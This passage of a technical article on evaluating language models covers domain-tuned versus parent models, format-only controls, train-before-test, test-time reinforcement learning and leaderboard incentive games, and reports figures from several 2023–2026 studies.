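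Several groups have compared Google's MedGemma with its parent, Gemma 3. According to *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), MedGemma was better in most specialties at 4 billion parameters, with the largest gain in diagnostic accuracy (0.241) in kidney disease. At 27 billion parameters, it had no advantage in kidney disease, neurology or radiology.

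*MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusion of a review of medical studies. MedGemma did better than Gemma when both worked from memory, but there was no significant difference when the prompt contained source material. This suggests that the medical training mainly improved recall. If users will have the documents to hand, the baseline should be the model without the extra training, with those documents in its prompt.

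Comparing a medically tuned model with some other general model can help a hospital choose between them, but it doesn't measure what the medical training did. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), MedGemma-4B improved on its parent model by about 17 percent in relative terms, while Qwen3-8B, with no medical tuning, had the highest average of all the models tested.

Even a comparison between a model and its parent can mix the effects of several changes. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes a family of German medical models made by training general models on medical web text. The models were then merged, meaning their weights were combined with those of other models, to restore instruction following. Each finished model therefore differs from its parent in both the medical training and the merging. To find out what the medical text contributed,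 a tester would need a second model that went through the same steps with ordinary German text.

### From a correlation to a limit

Bigoulaeva and colleagues used worked examples as a baseline for instruction tuning itself. They tuned 90 models, starting from Mistral 7B and the two smaller sizes of Llama 2, on instructions made from 37 existing datasets. Their main experiment had five conditions:

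- the base model with only the question;
- the base model with correct worked examples from the task's training data;
- the instruction-tuned model with only the question;
- a second tuned model, which wrote worked examples of its own before it answered;
- the base model with the examples that this second model had written.

The last condition tested whether the second model's examples helped a model without instruction tuning. On GSM8K, Llama 2 13B scored 52.0 percent with these examples, nearly as high as the 58.2 percent it scored with correct examples from the training data.

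The researchers then ranked the tests by difficulty under each condition and compared the rankings. For Llama 2 13B, the scores on 21 tests give a rank correlation of 0.68 between the instruction-tuned model and the base model with correct examples, where 1 would mean the same order. They argue from this that pretraining sets a limit on tuned models. Earlier research suggests that base models can only extrapolate from their pretraining data, and the same should be true of tuned models if they succeed and fail on the same tasks.

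The correlation supports this limit no better than it supports the claim about new abilities, because part of it comes from differences between the tests. Translation scores, for example, are low for every model because of how the metric works, and tests with two answer options are easier to guess than tests with five. Even the base model's scores without examples, which were at or below chance on most tests, have a correlation of 0.46 with the tuned model's scores.

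On the six tests least like the tuning data, tuning gave no advantage over prompting with examples. The base model with examples in its prompt scored slightly higher than the tuned model on all six. On questions about social situations, for instance, it scored 63.7 percent and the tuned model scored 61.1 percent.

But their experiment with related tasks removed from the tuning data suggests the opposite. In one version, Llama 2 13B was tuned on other language tasks but on none about whether one sentence follows from another. On MNLI, the tuned model scored 51.2 percent and the base model with examples scored 41.5. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the tuned model scored 66.3 and the base model with examples scored 51.5, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The QNLI result is a counterexample to the researchers' claim that tuned models could not solve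 any task that base models fail with examples, even though the tuned model had no direct practice on that type of task.

This doesn't prove that tuning created a new skill either. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report no prompt search like the one in the medical comparison, so a better prompt might have raised the base model's score. Testing a claim about what pretraining allows also requires changing the pretraining. A researcher could pretrain two models, one without a certain kind of text, then give both the same instruction tuning and see whether it makes up the difference.

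Evidence from inside the models also supports using worked examples as a baseline. Duan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning*, studied the hidden states of Llama 2, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Examples in the prompt changed these numbers much as tuning on the same examples would. But similar internal changes need not lead to equal scores, so the tester still has to score both the prompted and the tuned model.

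### How much of a gain can come from format

A prompt-only baseline understates the task skill of a base model that can't make good use of worked examples. A control trained only on the answer format, like the one in the invented example, avoids this problem. If its score rises nearly as much as the task-trained model's, most of the task-trained model's gain came from learning the format.

*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) gave early evidence that this can happen. Kung and Peng tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each task had a written definition. In one version of the training data, they reduced the definition to a list of allowed answers, or deleted it if the task had no fixed list. The resulting model did almost as well as one trained with the full definitions. In another version, they replaced the worked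 example in each prompt with one whose answer had the right form but was wrong. This made almost no difference with 50 or fewer training items per task.

They also compared the tuned model with a program that guessed at random from the allowed answers:

| Classification tasks | Allowed answers, % | Correct answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| T5 before tuning | 27 | 12.8 |
| T5 tuned on one item per task | 97 | 43 |
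| Random guesser | 100 | 42.6 |

Tuning more than tripled the score, but the tuned model did no better than guessing in the right format. With 200 items per task, however, the model reached 52 percent, about 9 points more than format alone could explain.

Format also affected which of two instruction-tuned models scored higher. T0 scored 34.0 percent and TK-Instruct 44.3 percent, but only 65 percent of T0's answers were on the list of allowed answers. When Kung and Peng made both models choose from the list, T0 scored 51.3 percent and TK-Instruct 47.1 percent.

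The model trained with altered definitions and examples still saw correct answers to the training questions, so these are not format-only controls. The results show that T5 made little use of the instructions during training, but not that it learned only the format. Later models depend on instructions more. Stanford researchers tuned Alpaca on 52,000 varied instructions, and its score on open-ended tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when Kung and Peng tested it with the reduced definitions.

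### Task training can teach instruction following

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that training on responses alone can teach a model to follow instructions in general. They deleted the requests from 1,030 request-response pairs and trained Llama 2 7B on the responses. Another language model then compared the trained model's replies to new requests with those of a model tuned on the complete pairs, with a correction for length. The response-only model won 43.3 percent of the time and the base model 2.4 percent, where 50 percent would mean equal quality.

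Results for an early OLMo model were similar, at 43.7 and 4.7 percent. This matters because OLMo's developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining, whereas nobody outside Meta can be sure whether Meta did so for Llama 2.

Base models apparently already connect requests with suitable responses. The Llama 2 base model gave a request's real response a higher probability than a response to some other request 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for the instruction-tuned model. The base model probably fails to answer because it gives an even higher probability to text that is not a response, such as another question.

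The researchers then trained base models on a single narrow task and again tested them on general requests. The table shows each model's win rate against the fully instruction-tuned version, in percent.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Grade-school word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
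| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

The paper's introduction reports a win rate of 23.7 percent for the Llama model trained on poetry, but the results section lists that figure for the one trained on word problems. Either way, training only on poems made the model much better at answering ordinary requests, and it answered them in prose. When asked how US states got their names, it wrote about geography and early settlers. The model trained on chess was the exception, answering almost everything with a chess game.

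A very simple change to the base model had a similar effect without any training. At each step, Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the probability of every possible next token *w*:

new probability of *w* ∝ P(*w*) × e^(*r*(*w*))

Here P is the base model's probability and *r* is a score from three handwritten rules. The rules make an ending more likely as the reply gets longer, penalise tokens that the reply already contains, and change the scores of 15 particular tokens. Hewitt's blog post, also called *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, gives some of the values. A repeated token scores −1.5, which divides its weight by about 4.5. After 100 tokens, the end marker scores 6, which multiplies its weight by about 400. With these rules, Llama 2 won 24.4 percent of comparisons, slightly more than after training on word problems.

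A base model trained on one task is therefore no longer a pure control for instruction following. In the two-by-two design, the interaction can then be large even if both models gain the same task skill.

The same problem affects claims about transfer. If a team trains a base model on word problems and its score on science questions rises, the model may have learned to reason, or it may only have started answering questions instead of continuing them. In the second case, training the base model on recipes would also raise its science score, and running this check takes little compute.

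### Building a format-only control

The contract company from the invented example could build a control in five steps:

1. **Define the format.** A correct reply is one of the class names listed in the prompt, with nothing after it.
2. **Choose unrelated content.** Use the same prompt layout as in the task training, but with different texts and classes, such as recipes that the model has to sort into soups, breads, salads and desserts.
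3. **Match the training.** Use the same number of examples, similar text lengths, the same number of passes through the data and an equally wide search over training settings. Choose the final checkpoint for both models on the same validation clauses.
4. **Check the format.** On contract clauses, the control should give a readable answer about as often as the task-trained model does.
5. **Check instruction following.** Test both models on a set of unrelated requests. If the task-trained model follows them better, its lead on contracts may not be all task skill.

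Sorting recipes also teaches the model something about sorting texts in general, which is useful here because the company wants to know what its labelled clauses added.

For some tasks, unrelated content in the same format is hard to find, so an evaluator can instead keep the real clauses and shuffle their labels. The shuffled labels must be independent of the right answers, so with four equally common classes, about a quarter of them will be correct by chance. Giving every clause a wrong label would leak information, because the model could learn which class never appears with a given kind of clause.

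Shuffled labels teach the model that a clause's text is unrelated to its class, so long training can make the model ignore the text. The control then scores too low, and the gain from real training looks too big. To limit this, the company can stop training the control once nearly all its answers are readable. In Kung and Peng's experiment, training on one item from each of 756 tasks was enough to reach that point.

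Several signs suggest that a control has leaked information about the task:

- Its accuracy keeps rising after the share of readable answers has levelled off. Learning the format can't explain the later improvement.
- A simple word-counting classifier, trained on the shuffled data, beats chance on the real test. The shuffling has then failed to break the link between clauses and classes.
- A tiny model that knows nothing about contracts beats chance after the same training.
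- The control favours the most common class. If 70 percent of the clauses are about payment and the shuffled labels keep that proportion, a model can score 70 percent by always answering "payment". Equal numbers of each label in the control data prevent this.

A control that scores far above the prompt-only baseline may have leaked information about the task, or the prompt may just have worked badly. Reading the base model's rejected answers helps to tell which happened. If most of them name the right class in a form the scoring program could not parse, the control has mainly fixed the format. If the program could parse them but they were wrong, and the control gets the same clauses right, a leak is more likely.

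The control can also score below the prompt-only baseline, as it did in the invented example. The company should then measure the gain from task training against the prompt-only score, because the model reached that score without further training.

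## Giving every model the same training before the test

In train-before-test, the tester gives every model the same training on the task before comparing them. This corrects for differences in earlier practice as well as for the answer format, which is all that a format-only control covers. If one developer had already put thousands of similar problems into pretraining, the shared training gives the other models a chance to catch up.

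### The procedure

The method has four steps:

1. **Choose task data.** It should resemble the test without containing any of its questions. A benchmark's own training set is the usual choice, and a collection of similar tests can stand in for it.
2. **Fine-tune every model on it.** All models get the same examples. The tester tries several learning rates, which control how far each update moves the weights, because a rate that suits one model can damage another.
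3. **Select a checkpoint on validation data.** For each model, the tester keeps the version that scores best on the validation set.
4. **Test.** Each selected version answers the test questions under the same scoring rules.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed the method, and Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) named it in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. The two studies carried it out differently:

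| | Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 56 base models, then 36 tuned ones | 61 models, base and tuned |
| Task data | 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, or 600,000 mathematics problems | Each benchmark's own training set, up to 50,000 examples |
| Weights trained | All | A small add-on |
| Passes through the data | 3 | 5 |
| Learning rates | A standard rate for each size, with exceptions | The best of three, chosen on validation data |

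### Newer base models against older ones

The 56 base models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided them into older and newer models at November 2023, because developers began to report using instruction data in pretraining and similar practices at about that time. They then asked whether the newer models score higher than older ones that used the same amount of computation.

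They estimated pretraining compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this formula, Llama 3 8B, with 15 trillion tokens, used about as much compute as Llama 2 70B, with 2 trillion. They fitted this equation to the scores on each test:

*A* = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r* + ε

- *A* is a model's accuracy, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing.
- *C* is pretraining compute. Scores stay at the guessing level until log *C* reaches *c*, then rise at a rate of α.
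- *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.
- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

As released, the newer models outscored the older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. After every model had trained on the same task data, the difference was about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more from the training, and many rose from chance-level scores to well above chance.

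The training settings may have suited the older models better. The researchers departed from their standard learning rates only for models whose scores fell after training, all of which were newer. They also checked MMLU by giving each newer model the best of five learning rates and leaving the older models unchanged. The estimated difference moved from half a point in the older models' favour to half a point in the newer models' favour.

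Moving the dividing date by two months in either direction made little difference. The result also held when models were divided by training language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by about 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and giving all the models the same training removed that lead too.

### Recreating the gap

If practice explains the newer models' lead, giving older models practice should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of the larger older models on the task data for one pass. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. They then trained both groups on the task data, and the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

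They also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only their compute and accuracy. On GSM8K, it was right 74 percent of the time. When the older models were replaced with versions trained on the task, it was right 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

The experiment shows that practice is enough to produce a gap of this size and that more practice can remove it. But the copies had practised on the same data the researchers later used to equalise the groups. A developer's practice data will differ from the tester's, so the correction may be less complete.

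### Leaked questions or practice with the format

The newer models' lead on MMLU could also come from leaked test questions. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored two other tests both by cloze, with the answer options hidden, and by option letter, as MMLU does. The table shows the gap, in points, between newer and older models at equal compute.

| Test | Cloze | Option letters | Option letters after training |
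|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Every column uses the same questions, so if the newer models had memorised them, they should have had some advantage under cloze scoring too. They had almost none, which makes practice with lettered options the better explanation. The training in the last column used questions from other tests, which suggests that task data needs to resemble the type of task but not the particular benchmark.

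On MMLU, switching to cloze scoring reduced the newer models' lead from about 7 points to 0.8. The researchers conclude that newer models do not necessarily know more than older ones with the same compute. But cloze scoring understates what strong models know, so it might hide a real difference in knowledge.

### Tests where a gap remained

The researchers also evaluated the same models on five harder tests. They did not collect new training data for these tests, so the results show how well the correction works when the training data matches the test less closely. The numbers are again the newer models' lead in points.

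| Test | As released | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge, ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro reduced to four options | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The newer models' remaining lead was statistically significant on the full MMLU-Pro and on the hardest MATH problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the training data was a poor match for these tests. Most of its questions had four options, so the models had little practice answering with letters after D, and its mathematics problems used much less typeset notation than MATH does. The lead was smaller and not significant on the four-option version of MMLU-Pro, which supports this explanation. For MATH, nobody has shown that better-matched data would close the gap, so the newer models may be somewhat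 better at hard mathematics.

GPQA's creators restrict access to its questions to keep them out of training data. The newer models still scored higher on it than the older ones when tested as released, but that lead almost disappeared after all the models received the same training. Restricting access to a benchmark's questions therefore does not prevent models from gaining an advantage by training on similar ones.

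### Progress and sudden abilities

Equal training also reduces the apparent progress over time. The researchers compared the best score at each level of compute before and after November 2023, and equal training shrank the improvement to about a sixth of its original size. Newer models still have a practical advantage, because many reach a given score with fewer parameters. Llama 3 8B, for example, nearly matches Llama 2 70B and takes much less compute to run.

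Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones suddenly do. On MMLU, older models scored no better than guessing until pretraining reached about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly the compute used for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After training on 64,000 task examples, they began to improve at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the compute used for the 410-million-parameter Pythia. Scores also became easier to predict, with a straight line against the logarithm of compute explaining 63 percent of the variation before this additional training and 95 percent after it.

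Some researchers had attributed such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried the Brier score, which takes account of the probability a model gives each option, but the jump on MMLU remained. It shrank steadily as they added task training, so a small model that scores at chance on a lettered multiple-choice test may lack practice with such tests rather than the knowledge they cover.

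### Instruction-tuned models

The 36 instruction and chat models followed the same pattern. Newer ones led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K before equal training, and the differences afterward were 0.1 and 2.7 points. The original leads were smaller than among base models, probably because the older tuned models had also trained on some benchmark-like questions, which instruction data often contains. Developers of early chat models such as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat aimed mainly for replies people would prefer, and only later put more weight on benchmark scores.

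These results compare newer tuned models with older ones, but don't compare tuned models with their own base models. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 such pairs. They trained each model separately for each of 24 benchmarks, then combined its scores into one overall score. In 18 of the 24 pairs, the base and tuned models ranked within two places of each other among 61 models. The base model ranked higher in 17 pairs.

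Instruction tuning therefore gave these models little advantage on such tests once both models in a pair had been trained on the task. The researchers even tried slightly more settings for the tuned models, training each with and without a chat template and keeping the better version. But rankings do not show the size of the differences, and a base model one place ahead may have scored almost the same. Nearly all the tests were also short questions with fixed options, so the result does not cover long answers or conversation.

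### Agreement between benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether equal training makes different benchmarks rank models in the same order. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ. For two benchmarks, it is

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings give a τ of 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. Averaged over all pairs of benchmarks, τ was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after training. If there are no ties, two benchmarks ranked two models in the same order 76 percent of the time before training and 88 percent after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Among the mathematics tests, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

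Putting five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, gave part of the benefit, with a τ of 0.61. One would expect this if examples are a weaker form of the same preparation.

Much of the agreement after training reflects model size. Large models beat small ones on almost any test once all of them know what to do. When the researchers compared only models of similar size, agreement was much lower:

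| Parameters, billions | τ as released | τ after training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Zhang and colleagues recommend the method for choosing a model to adapt, and people making that choice usually compare models of similar size. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks would agree on which of two models is better only about 64 percent of the time, even after training. Models of the same size are often close in skill, so some of the disagreement is noise. Whatever the cause, a ranking on one benchmark would be a poor guide to the best 7-billion-parameter model for sorting contracts.

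### The benchmarks left out

The choice of benchmarks also affects these averages. Zhang and colleagues began with 37 benchmarks that had at least 1,000 training examples. They dropped seven that require long generated answers, which are slow to test and too hard for small models. They dropped another five because more than 20 percent of the models did not improve after training, and one more because its ranking of the released models conflicted with the rankings from 23 other benchmarks.

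Removing the five benchmarks means that the remaining ones were chosen partly because the method worked on them. Most of the models that failed to improve had fewer than 500 million parameters and may have been too weak for the task. Still, training cannot equalise anything where it does not help, and keeping these benchmarks would probably have lowered the average agreement after training.

To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose that after training, the five benchmarks agreed with each other and with the remaining 24 only as well as the released-model average of 0.52. The overall average would then be 0.68 rather than 0.76, still well above 0.52. The main finding would probably hold, but it applies to tasks that nearly all of the models can learn from a training set.

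The sixth exclusion instead made the improvement from training look smaller. It removed a benchmark that disagreed with nearly all the others, which raised the average for the models as released.

### Predicting the result before training

Equal training could create a new ranking that reflects only how well each model responds to fine-tuning. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts ordinary text well. They used Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and research abstracts, all from 2025. Every model predated these texts, so none had seen them.

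Among base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at an average τ of 0.78. Someone choosing between base models can therefore get a useful first ranking from perplexity without training any of them.

For instruction-tuned models, the corresponding agreement was only 0.51. Instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting general text while often improving their benchmark scores, so a tuned model's perplexity is a poor guide to how well it will do after task training. These comparisons leave out the Gemma models because the way the testing software handled long texts made their perplexity look far too high.

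### Training without task data

Many tests have no training set. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, replace it with one labelled example and the test questions without their answers. Their method trains each model by reinforcement learning in two stages:

1. The model attempts the labelled example many times, and a program rewards correct answers. This teaches it what kind of answer the task requires.
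2. The model writes 32 answers to each test question. The most common answer counts as correct, and the program rewards every response that agrees with it.

The models are trained on the test questions without being given the correct answers. The researchers also trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had not just adapted to the questions they trained on.

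The main experiment compared Qwen2.5-Math base models with versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning. In published scores, the 7-billion-parameter versions led their base model by 27 points on average. After the two-stage training, the average gap almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. Results were similar for the 1.5-billion-parameter models. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had learned from a stronger model's written-out solutions, kept a consistent lead. Wang and Heckel suggest that this kind of training can add reasoning skill that the other methods did not.

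The 27-point figure comes from earlier papers, whereas the researchers measured the later scores themselves. The earlier tests may have used other prompts, length limits and checkers, so part of the change could come from the new test conditions. Their results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters show both scores moving:

| MATH500, percent correct | Published | After two-stage training |
|---|---|---|
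| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| Version trained further for reasoning | 50.0 | 46.3 |

Most of the change comes from the rise in the base model's score, but the other model's score also fell by almost 4 points. To separate the effect of training from that of test conditions, the researchers would also need to run the untrained models in their own set-up.

Even with that correction, a smaller gap would not prove that task familiarity explained all of the original gap. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time and gives each of three wrong answers 20 percent of the time. The right answer usually wins the vote, so rewarding agreement with the vote raises the model's accuracy on that question from 40 towards 100 percent. If a wrong answer were the most common, accuracy would fall towards zero.

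The second stage therefore teaches a model to give its most common answer more consistently. A model that has had reinforcement learning on mathematics may already be consistent and have less to gain. The shrinking gap is good evidence that the base model could often find the right answer. But giving that answer reliably is an improvement for users, and it is a different skill from knowing the format.

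### A clinical test

Wang and Heckel also used their method on MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark in which a model reads a patient's records and chooses among four diagnoses. It has no training set, and making one would require doctors to label cases. For this test the researchers used four labelled cases, one per diagnosis, rather than a single example.

Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9 percent before training, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and 42.3 percent afterwards. MedGemma-4B, which is already instruction-tuned, rose from 69.4 to 86 percent. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models reached about the same level as human doctors had in an earlier study. Gemma-3-1B's initial score therefore understated its ability, but it remained far behind MedGemma after the same training. The comparison with doctors is less fair because the models had trained on the unlabelled test cases.

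The first stage was essential here. When the researchers skipped it for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93 percent of its responses. The second stage gives unanimous answers the full reward whether or not they are right, and accuracy ended at 25 percent. But on MATH500, a mathematics model improved even without the first stage, because its most common answers were already good enough to learn from.

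Majority voting is also unsuitable for some tasks, such as writing programs. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so matching text does not reliably indicate which programs work.

### Potential and present performance

A score after training measures what a model can do once someone has prepared it for the task, not what it can do as released. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. They call what they measure "model potential" and recommend reporting it alongside the released model's score. The score after training matters to the company that sorts contract clauses only if the company plans to train whichever model it buys.

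A harder objection is that the training may teach the skill the tester wants to compare. Six hundred thousand mathematics problems with solutions can teach a model a lot of mathematics. If earlier practice had made one model better at mathematics, that practice would be a mediator, and giving every model the same training would remove a real difference in skill.

The emergence results suggest that task training continues to have an effect over many examples. After 6,400 examples, the compute at which MMLU scores began to rise had fallen by about half. Between 6,400 and 64,000 examples, it fell by another factor of ten. Learning to reply with a letter should take far fewer examples, but the model that Gu and colleagues tracked was slow to learn to connect letters with options. The models could therefore have been learning the format, the skill or both from the later examples.

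Zhang and colleagues cite the perplexity result as evidence that their rankings reflect something the models had before the training. The result supports the order of the models, but the training could still have taught them something, since improving every model's skill by a similar amount would leave the order unchanged.

A tester can learn more by recording scores after different amounts of training. If two models score the same after a few dozen examples, the original gap was probably due to format. If they score the same only after 50,000, the weaker model may have had to learn the task itself. A format-only control at each amount would help distinguish these explanations.

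### The choice of training data

The result can also depend on which training data the tester picks. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four public reasoning collections, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. The tester's choice of data could therefore considerably change how skilled a model appears, and readers may barely notice that choice.

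Varying the labelled example in their own method changed the score by less than 1 point. That was a less demanding test of stability than the one that produced the 16-point range, because it only drew a different question from the same benchmark, while the other test replaced the whole source of the data. A fairer test would take the labelled example from another benchmark. The 16-point range also concerns one model's score, whereas train-before-test is meant for ranking models. If all the models' scores rose and fell together, their ranking could still be stable.

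A study that uses fine-tuning should therefore repeat the comparison with training data from at least two sources and say whether the order of the models changes. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using each benchmark's own training set, and they ask the creators of future benchmarks to provide one. But even an official training set can be a poor match for the test. According to Wang and Heckel, MMLU's training questions are mostly reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge.

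### Cost and closed models

The cost of equal training depends heavily on the amount of data. Wang and Heckel timed three ways of evaluating Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K:

| Method | Training | Testing | Total relative to direct evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evaluation | none | 19 minutes | 1 |
| Two-stage reinforcement learning | 107 minutes | 19 minutes | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning on task data | 10 hours | 19 minutes | 32 |

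The fine-tuning used the large mathematics collections from the study of 56 models, so a smaller training set would have needed less compute. Direct evaluation used unusually much compute here because the model answered every question 32 times. With one answer per question, both kinds of training would need far more compute relative to evaluation. For the 56 models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 GPU-hours for training and 400 for testing.

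Zhang and colleagues reply that testers can save money by using fewer benchmarks, since different benchmarks rank models more similarly after training. That works when the models differ greatly in size, but agreement stays low among models of similar size, so a tester comparing those would still need several benchmarks.

Testers often can't train closed models, because some companies don't let customers fine-tune them. The researchers argue that these companies are at fault and hope the method will encourage them to allow fine-tuning. The researchers may be right, but testers still can't get a result for those models. Even a company that offers fine-tuning may choose the learning rate itself or change only part of the model, so outsiders can't be sure that a closed model received the same training as an open one.

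### What developers would do

The comparisons so far used models that were already finished. If a leaderboard announced that it would train every entry, developers might prepare their models differently. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) study this in *Leaderboard Incentives*, an ICML 2026 paper that treats a benchmark as a game.

The organiser first decides how much task training to give every model. Each developer then decides how much extra benchmark practice to pay for. A model's score depends on its underlying quality and the total practice it gets from the organiser and its developer. A developer's payoff is the reward for its model's rank minus the cost of the extra practice.

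A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own. The researchers prove that current benchmarks generally have no such equilibrium. For example, if two models are similar, the weaker one can overtake the stronger with a little practice, and the stronger one can then do the same. When practice becomes too expensive and one developer gives up, the other cuts back because it no longer needs as much, and overtaking it becomes affordable again.

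The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, there is exactly one equilibrium if the organiser provides enough task training. In that equilibrium, no developer gives its model extra task training, and the ranking follows the models' underlying quality. Each additional hour of training helps less than the one before, so once the organiser has trained every model, a developer would need an enormous amount of extra training to move up a place in the ranking.

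In a case study with Qwen2.5 models, the organiser's training lasted 3,000 steps, and a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. The five models had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and each was at least twice as large as the next smallest. It would be much easier to change the order of two models of almost equal quality.

The game in *Leaderboard Incentives* gives each model a single level of quality for the benchmark, and the ranking can be correct only if the better of two equally practised models scores higher. The proof depends on this setup, so it cannot answer the objection that task training may erase real differences in skill. It does show that organisers could remove much of the reward for practising on a benchmark without detecting who has practised.

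### Cheaper substitutes

Soft-prompt tuning is one way to prepare a model without changing its weights. A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. The tester places extra lists in front of the question and uses training examples to adjust only the numbers in those lists. These lists work like a prompt but need not correspond to any words.

In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, a soft prompt of 20 positions has 81,920 adjustable numbers, which take up about 160 kilobytes at two bytes each. An 8-billion-parameter model has about 100,000 times as many weights. The soft prompt has little room to store a new skill, so a large gain from it is better evidence that the model already had the skill than the same gain from full fine-tuning. It isn't proof, because the soft prompt can still store some information about the task, such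 as which class is most common.

To compare models, the tester would give each the same examples, number of positions and search over learning rates. Larger models use a longer list of numbers for each position, so the same number of positions gives them somewhat more to adjust. The method mainly reduces memory and storage. Computing time falls less because each training step still runs through the whole model. The method also needs labelled data and access to the model's internals, which rules out most closed models. Before replacing fine-tuning with this method, a tester should try both on a few models and check that they produce the same ranking.

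Another approach skips training and tests whether a base model can recognise a good answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use it in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* to predict which base models will do well after post-training. They wrote criteria for good answers to requests involving medicine, law, finance, complex instructions and creative writing. For each request, one language model wrote two answers of similar length, one that met all the criteria and one that broke between one and five of them. A second language model checked both. The base model was shown two solved examples and then chose between the answers.

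Across 16 base models with 4 billion to about a trillion parameters, scores correlated at above 0.9 with the results of the models' instruction-tuned versions on tests from the same fields. MMLU scores, by contrast, were only weakly related to the tuned models' results on medical conversations.

Both sets of scores tend to rise with model size, so the high correlation may partly reflect larger models doing better at everything. Li and colleagues found more direct support when they trained three base models by reinforcement learning on medical conversations. Qwen3-4B finished ahead of the larger Qwen2.5-7B and behind Qwen2.5-14B, as their method had predicted. Three models are too few to show how often such predictions would be right.

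The task also seems to require some skill with its format. Guessing between two answers should give about 50 percent, but Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4 percent and Gemma3-4B 45.4 percent on the easiest pairs. Scores that far below chance, over thousands of pairs, suggest some replies were unreadable or the models favoured certain answers for reasons unrelated to quality. Comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, in both orders, would show how much of a low score comes from failing to choose.

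## Tests that score instruction following and task skill separately

Giving every model the same preparation evens out differences in instruction following but doesn't measure them. To score the two abilities separately, a tester needs questions on which failing to follow the instruction leads to a different answer from failing at the task. One way is to keep the questions and change only the instruction, so that a model that solves the task but ignores the instruction gives a recognisable wrong answer. The other is to apply one instruction to several tasks. A model that follows the instruction on sentiment tasks but not on logic tasks can understand it but has trouble combining it with the harder task.

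### One review, two instructions

Suppose a film review reads "Two hours I will never get back", which is negative. The tester asks the model to label it positive or negative, and then, in a separate prompt, asks for the opposite of the correct label. There are four possible results:

| Ordinary instruction | Swapped instruction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| negative | positive | The model judged the review correctly and followed the swap |
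| negative | negative | It judged correctly but ignored the swap |
| positive | negative | It misjudged the review and followed the swap |
| positive | positive | It misjudged the review and ignored the swap |

In the last row, the model's two mistakes cancel, so it gives the requested answer to the swapped question. A single review is weak evidence because a model that guesses will produce each pattern about a quarter of the time. The tester therefore needs many reviews, half of them positive.

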